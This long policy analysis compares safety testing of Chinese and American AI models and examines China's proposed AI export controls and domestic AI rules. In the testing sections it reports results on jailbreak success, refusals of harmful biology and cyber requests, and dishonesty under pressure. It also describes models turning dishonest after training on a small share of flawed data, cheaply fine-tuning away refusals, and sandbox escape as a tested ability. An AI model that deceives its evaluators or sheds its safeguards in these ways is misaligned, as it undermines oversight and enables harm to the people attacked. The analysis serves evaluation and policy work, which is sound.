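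According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform's report for the third quarter of 2025 found that the highest risk index reached by any model had risen over the previous year by 31 percent in cyberattack, 38 percent in biology, 17 percent in chemistry and 50 percent in loss of control. Trends in each developer's models are more useful, because a record high can never fall and a single high-risk model can raise it. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in all four fields. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in cyberattack, biology and chemistry. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. The sharp increase in loss-of-control risk came from xAI's Grok, an American model family.

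Many models from both countries did poorly on the underlying tests. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of the models refused more than 80 percent of the time, and 35 percent refused less than 20 percent of the time. In a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, only 40 percent of the models scored above 80 out of 100. On MASK, a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80, and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early indicator of loss-of-control risk, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is reasonable, but the link is indirect, because lying under pressure doesn't show that a model would resist being switched off.

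According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is fairly simple, and training it to be honest under pressure is probably harder, which may explain the difference. On 12 August Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so a change in method may explain some of the increase. The platform follows developers from several countries, so this finding describes frontier models in general and does not measure Chinese models separately.

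### The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT

The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the most technical risk reports from a Chinese public body. Version 1.5 of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers five risks: cyberattack, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and self-replication. The first version, from 2025, also covered biological and chemical risks and collusion between agents. Version 1.5 has no new results on those, which is unfortunate because foreign testers find large differences in refusals in biology.

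Liu and colleagues selected eight Chinese and five American models. Their cyber test, PACEbench, contains 32 simulated environments: 17 with a single vulnerable machine, seven with several machines, five that require an attacker to move from one machine to the next, and three behind a web application firewall, a common defence. A model gets up to five attempts at each environment. The total score is a weighted average of the four groups, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

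| Model | Developer | Single machine | Several machines | Chained machines | Behind a firewall | Total | Total if no model beat a firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
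| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column is necessary because the report contradicts itself. According to its text, no model got past a firewall, but in its table of scores Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each completed one of the three firewall tasks. If the text is right, GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen3-max shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02, which is negligible on 32 tasks, though the order of the top three stays the same.

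No model completed the hardest attack, which ran through two linked networks. Claude and Gemini got into the first machine but got no further. These tests ended in January 2026, and their results are already out of date. By July, K3 had completed a much longer attack, although in a different test and with far more computing time.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of its training data was flawed. Safety reminders gave only superficial protection when agents picked up bad behavior from their own stored memories and tools. These results apply to developers in any country who fine-tune a model or let an agent keep a memory.

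In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could cause real harm without changes. According to Concordia AI, the models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced jailbreaks and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT tested no American models, so its ratings can't show whether these models were riskier than American ones.

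### The same developers under Chinese and foreign tests

The best way to detect bias in a tester would be to compare Chinese and foreign results for the same version of a model, but too few versions have both. For example, the Shanghai laboratory tested GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2, while CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In the rougher comparisons that are possible, Chinese and foreign results mostly agree.

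In autumn 2025, CAISI and CAICT both found that DeepSeek's models, or groups of models that included them, were easy to jailbreak. American bias is unlikely to explain this finding, since CAICT had no reason to make Chinese models look bad. The Shanghai laboratory ranked two American models above every Chinese model in cyberattack, and CAISI and AISI found the same order with later models. Concordia AI gave its most consistently low risk indices to two American model families.

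CAICT, a Chinese tester, observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A Chinese model could therefore pass most of the tests its developer cares about and do badly on CAISI's biology questions, without either tester being wrong.

The testers' interests may still affect which models they choose. The Shanghai laboratory tested 13 models, but none of its own InternLM models and none from DeepSeek. The strongest Anthropic model it tested was Sonnet 4.5, which AISI describes as below the frontier in cyber capability, so the comparison probably understates the lead of the best American models. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos has argued publicly that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities, and his organisation's result supports that view. However, CAISI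 and AISI found the same lack of refusals on cyber tasks.

### Nationality, open weights and age

GLM-5.2 is a good case for comparing safety at equal capability because it roughly matches Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. The Claude and GPT models had stronger safeguards in CAISI's tests, but CAISI tested them as the public gets them, including separate filters that the developers run on their own servers. It tested the Chinese models as downloaded weights with no added filters. The results are a fair comparison of what an attacker faces but a poor one of how carefully each company trained its model, since some of the American advantage comes from filters that no open-weight developer can force a user to keep. Z.ai can add filters to its own hosted service, which CAISI did not test.

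Comparing more than two developers helps to separate nationality from openness. HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford University, includes HarmBench, which measures how well a model refuses harmful requests. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives these scores, where 1 is the best possible:

| Model | Developer | Weights | HarmBench | Average of five safety tests |
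|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Open | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Closed | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Meta's open model did as well as Google's closed one, and DeepSeek's did slightly better than xAI's. The difference between the best and worst American companies (0.58 on HarmBench) was more than twice the difference between DeepSeek and the American average (0.25). The table includes only one Chinese model, so it can't represent Chinese developers as a group. But its results are consistent with Concordia AI's broader data from the same period, in which open and closed models had similar safety scores except in biology, where open ones did notably worse. More recently, the non-profit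 Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed American models.

Some of the poor reputation also comes from old test results. R1 was one of the first Chinese models that foreigners tested heavily, and people still quote its results. GLM-5.2 resisted both jailbreaks and hijacking much better than R1, and Concordia AI's data shows that misuse safeguards have improved since R1. The tests used different questions, so they don't give a rate of improvement, but a figure like 94 percent should not be used to describe current Chinese models.

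The remaining explanation is that Chinese companies put less work into safety. The best evidence for this in the test results is how readily their models answer sensitive biology questions. Refusal training works on open-weight models until someone removes it, so the companies could have trained their models to refuse more of these questions. But developers may have judged that the questions were useful to scientists. There are recent signs of more effort. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay was short but had a commercial cost, and Z.ai announced the reason itself. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October that Kimi was curbing cyber offence.

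Someone who downloads a leading Chinese model gets weaker safeguards than someone who uses a Claude or GPT model of similar ability. Open weights explain a good part of this difference, and the developers' choices explain much of the rest. The evidence does not support a general claim that Chinese models are less safe than American ones, because xAI's results have been about as bad as DeepSeek's and the deception studies found no clear difference between the two countries' models.

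Prompt language could also change the comparison. CAISI did not report separate refusal rates for Chinese and English requests to GLM-5.2. A developer that has to satisfy Chinese regulators may have trained its model more thoroughly on harmful requests in Chinese. If so, English tests would underestimate the model's safeguards for Chinese users, though they would still be the right tests for estimating what an English-speaking attacker could get. American models may have stronger safeguards in English, because their developers have most of their data in that language. A tester could easily check this by translating the 30 cyber requests and running them again on the same models.

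## Open-weight releases, their spread and Beijing's proposed limits

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers cannot recall them or stop users from removing their safeguards. Removing safeguards is also cheap. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained away nearly all the refusals of Meta's Llama 2 70B with one graphics processor and less than $200. When people run a model on their own machines, there is also no operator to notice if a user requests an attack in separate pieces.

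The lack of an operator matters less for the largest models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least 18 of them. Most people who use K3 therefore go through a hosting company, which can monitor them if it chooses. A well-funded criminal group could rent the chips, but a lone fraudster would probably pick a smaller model.

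Open release also has benefits for safety. Outside researchers can examine the model, which is why the American and British institutes could test GLM-5.2 so thoroughly. Defenders get the same tools as attackers, at a price that a hospital or a small country can afford. Open weights also make it harder for a few companies, or the governments that regulate them, to decide who may use advanced AI. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, says that businesses gain control over where the model runs, what happens to their data and what it costs. An Indian company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides later.

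### Downloads, traffic and customers

These risks and benefits matter more when more people use the models, and the most quoted evidence of use is downloads from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American companies. Alibaba's Qwen has been among the most downloaded model families in the world.

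Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests certain model files. A company that serves a million customers from one stored copy may add only one download, while an automated test that fetches a fresh copy every hour adds about 720 a month. Small models also get far more downloads than large ones because they run on ordinary computers, so a high total may be weak evidence about the models that worry safety researchers. Hugging Face's count also excludes copies downloaded from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

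Derived models are made by training or compressing an existing model. They are better evidence that people are building on a model, though many are experiments that nobody else uses. Stanford researchers reported in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that 63 percent of the new derived models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Derived models matter for safety mainly because each may have lost some of the original's safeguards, and its maker may never have checked.

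Routing services, which pass requests from developers to many different models, come closer to measuring use. *State of AI* (2025), written by OpenRouter, the best-known of these services, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of OpenRouter's tokens over a year and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Colville reports that a DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash, ranked first on the service in October 2026. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare prices, and its figures leave out both ChatGPT's users and anyone who runs a model privately. Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one agent reading long documents can use more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions.

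Evidence on adoption by companies and governments is mostly anecdotal, and there seems to be no reliable count of how many large organisations depend on Chinese models, or for what. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that its customer service relied heavily on Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme built a Southeast Asian language model on Qwen. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices, mainly out of concern about data reaching China. A government can avoid that problem by running a copy of the model on its own servers.

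Chinese open-weight models are clearly in wide use among developers and were probably the leading choice for new open-weight projects by late 2025. The figures don't show that these models have a large share of all AI use.

### What is known of the harm

The broadest documented misuse is in cyberattacks. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson recount that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The number of countries isn't a measure of how much the model contributed. The hackers might have managed without it, or with an American model.

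Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic could detect the attacks and close the accounts because the group used Claude through Anthropic's own service. When attackers run a model themselves, investigators have to rely on traces left on the victim's network. Fewer known cases involving open-weight models would therefore be weak evidence that they cause less harm.

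Marginal risk, the harm that would not have happened without the release, is what matters for policy. Nobody has measured it for any Chinese release. It was probably low while open models were well behind closed ones and could do little that a web search could not. It rises as open models improve, because an attacker who would be caught on a closed service can use a capable open model instead. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

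### Why companies publish weights and Beijing has approved

Chinese companies give away models that are expensive to build mostly because they are behind and foreigners have reasons not to trust them. ChinaTalk (2026) argues that publishing weights and architectures has won these companies trust, brand recognition and users around the world, but has reduced their revenue. A German manufacturer may refuse to send its designs to a server in Hangzhou but be willing to run the same model on a server in Munich. The lost revenue matters less for Alibaba, since a customer who likes Qwen may rent Alibaba's servers to run it.

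These reasons weaken as a company catches up. A developer with one of the world's best models can charge for it, and open release lets rivals in China and abroad learn its methods. Alibaba, which has released both open and closed models, did not release the weights of its latest flagship.

The government's reasons for supporting open release overlap with the companies'. Cheap, adaptable models spread AI through the Chinese economy and give Beijing something to offer poorer countries. Xinhua (2026) reports that the commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. Foreign developers who build on Chinese models also become familiar with Chinese tools and standards. Xi endorsed openness at the July conference, and Colville describes open release as a key part of the leadership's AI strategy.

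Even so, officials were considering limits that same month. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about tighter controls on technology exports. Moonshot had announced K3 five days before that report.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export, which China has kept since 2001. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that revisions have tended to follow China's technological strengths. The July 2025 revision, for example, added battery manufacturing technologies. The new draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in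 biomedicine. Companies could not export 14 of them and would need a licence for the other 26. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

The prohibited AI entries fall into four groups, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists:

- AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
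- models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category
- high-performance agents for use in those same sensitive systems
- accurate systems for detecting faked content in data that crosses China's borders.

Colville adds that the malicious-code thresholds include escaping from sandboxes and self-replication, two abilities that researchers on loss of control also test for.

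The restricted entries are broader and include some agents, AI chip designs, software for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, tools that find security flaws, voice recognition, and translation between Chinese and minority languages. The entry that matters most for open weights covers a large model's core technology, meaning the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and inference.

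A model falls under that entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten at the time of export.

Press accounts have differed on whether a model's size alone can make it subject to licensing. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combined the parameter threshold with training on "important data", a category below core data, so a huge model trained only on ordinary web text might need no licence. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the official annex, treat the three tests as alternatives and important data as a separate ground for control. National Law Review (2026), Akin and ChinaTalk agree. The important-data entry also has exceptions, for instance if the data was legally public, or if it made up no more than 0.1 percent of the total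 and the developer met several other conditions. A model covered by one of these exceptions can still need a licence because of its size.

No Chinese model currently reaches the compute threshold. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. The same threshold appears in a 2023 order by President Biden and in a California law, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice.

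Chinese models can be very large and still stay under the compute limit because they use a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the network works on each token. A common estimate of training compute is

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), training would have taken 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A model of the same size with every parameter active would need 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, well over the limit.

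The threshold of two trillion parameters therefore has more effect. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above it: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had models near or above one trillion parameters and may well cross the threshold with their next releases. A company could also design a model with 1.9 trillion parameters to stay below it.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. The draft refers to public rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, which can cover overall performance, a special skill, worldwide usage, training efficiency or safety. There is no official list of which rankings count. A cheap, popular model might need a licence because it came ninth on OpenRouter, and a model could in principle need one because it ranked highly for safety. Rankings also change. K3 fell from third to ninth on one index in two months,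 and a few more American releases would have pushed it out of the top ten.

### What would happen to a model the size of K3

The draft rules would largely not apply to K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July, because they exclude technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. The exclusion would not cover anything Moonshot has kept private, such as its training code.

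A new model of the same size would need a licence because of its parameter count alone. National Law Review points out that a first release doesn't count as "already public", so the developer could not avoid the rule by publishing the model. The developer's obligations would depend on how the model leaves China.

| What the developer does with a new 2.8-trillion-parameter model | Treatment under the draft |
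|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an API, app or website, from servers in China | No licence for the model |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Gives the weights to one foreign company | Ordinary licence |
| Exports a model trained on core data, by any route that transfers the technology | Prohibited |

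To get an ordinary licence, an exporter must obtain a letter of intent before serious negotiations and then apply for the licence itself. An automatic licence should be much easier to get. The ministry described it as *jibao jichu* (即报即出), roughly "report and export". Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for goods have existed since 2004 and usually take ten working days. That is about as long as Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3, and would make little difference to a six-month lag.

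In the table, giving the weights to a single foreign cloud company requires more permission than giving them to everyone. This is odd from a safety point of view, because a single company could monitor users and close accounts. A developer that wanted Microsoft to host its model could publish the weights under an automatic licence, and Microsoft could then download them. The ordinary licence would mostly affect companies that want foreigners to host a model without publishing its weights. Selling access from China would be simpler still, which gives companies a small reason to stop publishing weights.

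The malicious-code ban could be a bigger obstacle for a K3-sized model. A general-purpose model that writes working exploits and escapes test environments has some of the abilities on the prohibited list, even if its developer built it for office work. Prohibited technology gets no automatic licence. It is unclear whether officials would apply the ban to a general-purpose model, and the answer may matter more for safety than the parameter threshold.

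### The registration rule already in force

Until the final catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry. The rule has applied since 16 October, including to exports already under way on that date. Companies must register if they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or transfer ownership or control of it to a foreign party, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. National Law Review describes registration as a filing that needs no approval.

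Open release isn't listed separately among these cases, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example, and an open-weight release normally comes with a licence that foreigners can use. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. Companies seem to have read it that way. On 22 October, less than a week after the rule appeared, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an interest in showing that the process was painless, but the speed suggests that officials weren't trying to stop releases.

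### Four explanations for the draft

The ministry presents the draft as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said that AI for generating malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" in the wrong hands, and that controls would help keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences made a similar case in Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). The malicious-code ban is good evidence for this explanation, since it covers abilities that also worry foreign safety researchers. The treatment of large models is evidence against it, because none of the published conditions for an automatic licence requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or keep its safeguards in place. The draft also covers translation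 software for minority languages, which is hard to explain as a threat to humanity but could matter to a state that monitors those minorities.

Others see the draft as a bargaining tool. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01 says China now has its own leverage against American chip controls. The timing is consistent with this view, since the draft came out a month before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen and a few months after Washington had threatened sanctions over distillation. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) shows that the commerce ministry rejected the distillation accusation. Beijing set a precedent in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue while the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok. But the ministry was already consulting companies in July, and the threat is weaker than the one China can make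 with rare earths. A factory needs new magnets every month, while a foreign company can go on using the Chinese model it has already downloaded, so Beijing could only threaten to withhold later models.

There is a stronger case that the draft is meant to protect Chinese industry. It puts AI alongside solar cells and gene therapy, two fields where Chinese companies have technology that foreigners want to buy. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that American investment rules have pushed Chinese start-ups to move abroad, citing an AI video company that took its whole team and technology to the United States. The registration rule covers such moves. ChinaTalk connects the rule to Manus, an agent start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, a deal Beijing later had reversed. Under the new rules, officials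 could stop such a sale as an unlicensed export. Industrial protection also explains why the draft covers training methods and source code, which companies usually keep private even when they publish weights.

Finally, the ministry may want information. It told reporters that one purpose of registration is to learn about the demand for technology exports. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register, and expects Beijing to use the data to decide what to license. Colville also thinks the priority is monitoring, though he adds that the ministries would gain a way to delay or block releases if they wanted one.

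These explanations are compatible, and different entries probably have different purposes. The malicious-code ban looks like security policy, and the ownership rules look like industrial policy. For open weights, the evidence best supports the view that Beijing wants to know what companies are about to publish and to be able to stop it, though so far it has shown little sign of wanting to stop much. A refused or long-delayed automatic licence would be the clearest evidence that this had changed, and the reason for the refusal would show whether officials worried more about danger or about giving away an advantage.

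### Sorting models by danger instead of size

The draft proposes a tiered system, with free export for most AI, automatic licences for open releases of the largest models, ordinary licences for private transfers, and a ban on a few technologies. Many people who want to limit the risks of open weights without ending open release also favour tiers, but usually based on what the models can do.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at hacking, but no Z.ai model reaches the two-trillion-parameter threshold. GLM-5.3 would therefore need a licence only if it made a top-ten list or fell under one of the cyber entries. ERNIE 5.0 is over the threshold, so it would need a licence even if it had no hacking ability.

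The main argument for basing limits on model size is that size is easier to check than capability. A regulator can read the parameter count from the files, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and may miss some. The European Union's AI Act combines a compute threshold with testing. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and requires its developer to test it, even if the weights are open. China's largest training runs exceed that threshold.

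Beijing could do something similar by making an automatic licence conditional on a test, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory could run. Models below a set level would be released as they are now. For models above that level, officials could require a period of hosted access first, so that defenders could fix the flaws the model finds before attackers got the weights. This is my extension of the draft, and neither ministry has proposed it.

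Developers can also make the model itself less dangerous. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks that leaving offensive cyber material out of the training data is a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness. This should last longer than refusal training, because an attacker who removes a model's refusals doesn't teach it what it never learned. An attacker with enough data and computing power could still train the model on the missing material. Leaving out this material also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills.

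### Since comments closed

The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries had not published a final catalogue by early December. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the revision as a proposal. The commerce ministry has kept issuing other controls. On 30 November it announced that it would require export licences for some legged robots from 29 December, citing their military uses, according to ITHome. That measure is based on a different law and doesn't indicate what will happen to open-weight models.

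The draft may already be affecting what companies release. Ding and Anderson connect it to the reduced cyber abilities of the latest Chinese models and mention Alibaba's closed flagship in the same account. The timing suggests a link, but Alibaba was closing some models well before October, and Chinese developers had watched American companies restrict their own strongest systems for months. The draft also gives companies a reason to publish soon, because anything released before the final rules take effect should count as already public. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that makes models run more efficiently. Colville thinks DeepInfer might have needed a licence under the new rules because it speeds up inference for a model that was first on OpenRouter. For now, DeepSeek and all other developers only have to register.

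## What Chinese rules require of advanced AI developers

Chinese developers must test a chatbot before they offer it to the public in China, mostly for content the state forbids. No binding rule specifically requires them to check whether a model could deceive its testers, break out of a test environment or help someone make a biological weapon. Government-backed guidance describes all these dangers, so China's regulation of frontier AI can look stricter than it is.

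### Which documents bind a developer

| Document | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its standing committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, amended from January 2026 |
| Regulation ("measures") | State Council or ministries | Binding | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding on the products it covers | Labels for AI-generated content |
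| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary unless a rule or contract refers to it | Security requirements for generative AI |
| Framework or practice guide | TC260 and similar bodies | None | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| Expert draft | Legal scholars | None | Model AI laws |

Voluntary documents can still affect how regulators treat companies. In *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection*, Li and Zhou (2026) expect changes to a recommended privacy standard to affect how regulators enforce the law. According to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that TC260's latest framework isn't mandatory but that regulators can measure companies against it. The Cyberspace Administration oversaw the framework and also decides whether a company's chatbot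 can launch, so companies have a good reason to follow it.

News reports often blur the difference between what Chinese policy requires and what it encourages. In May 2026 three agencies issued a policy on AI agents. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, described it as rules that require developers to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. The policy seems milder in an English translation on a security blog, *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026), where the passage on standards "encourages" companies to follow them and "supports" writing mandatory ones for fields such as healthcare and transport.

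### The 2023 measures and the tests before launch

The most important binding rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Unlike the April 2023 draft, the final text explicitly exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

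A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing, and in practice this includes general chatbots. The company sends the provincial cyberspace office its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a report on its own safety tests. The national office then reviews the application. The filing works much like a licence because officials can hold up the launch.

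The tests follow a TC260 document of February 2024, which became a recommended national standard in 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, unfair competition |
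| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Harm to health, privacy or reputation |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong medical information |

Under the 2024 version, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Testers also draw at least 300 questions from a separate bank of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The model also fails if it refuses more than 5 percent of a third set of questions that it should answer. This stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

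Only eight of the 31 risks are in the first group, but that understates how much the tests concern politics. The refusal questions need to cover only the first two groups, and the blocked-keyword list must have more words for the first group than for any other. The first group also includes pornography and terrorism, so not all of it is political. None of the 31 risks specifically covers helping a user make a pathogen or attack a computer network. A model could therefore answer detailed questions about dangerous viruses and still pass, which may partly explain why GLM-5.2 answered so many of CAISI's biology questions.

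### Other binding rules

The standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article on AI, which promises state support for research and better risk monitoring. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, describes the article as a policy signal that creates no new duties for AI developers. The amendment also raised fines, which may matter more because the interim measures rely on this law for many of their penalties. A company that fails to block prohibited information can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases.

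Since November 2025, companies that run networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Most have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report. Whether an incident counts as serious depends largely on the damage, such as leaked data on a million people or direct losses of 5 million yuan. An AI agent that broke into another company's systems could well trigger this requirement, but a model that deceived its evaluators or left a sandbox (a closed test environment) without damaging anything probably would not.

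The rules on human-like AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, address psychological harm. They cover services that provide continuous emotional interaction and exempt tutoring bots and office assistants. Companies can't offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The draft had required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China thinks regulators removed requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale.

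### One model from training to public launch

To see when officials can intervene, suppose a company in Beijing trains a large general-purpose model, uses it internally for some months, publishes the weights and then launches a chatbot.

| Stage | What the company must do | What regulators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the project | Have an ethics committee review it; some high-risk projects need a second, expert review | Supervise the review system |
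| Training | Use lawful data and follow annotation rules, if the model will serve the public | Inspect the data and algorithms |
| Internal use | No AI-specific filing or safety test | Use general cybersecurity and data powers |
| Publishing weights | Register with the commerce ministry if the technology is on the export list | Possibly require a licence later, under Announcement 48 |
| Preparing a public launch | Test for the 31 risks and file the results | Delay or refuse the launch |
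| Running the chatbot | Remove illegal content, label output, protect minors, report serious incidents | Inspect, fine or suspend the service |

The ethics review is the only AI-specific check that clearly comes before training. The industry ministry and nine other bodies finalised the rules for it in April 2026, and they apply to universities and research institutes as well as companies. The draft asked for ethics committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase. However, an organisation can have its own committee do the review or pay an outside service centre to do it. Officials have not yet settled much of the detail, including how reviewers should assess risk.

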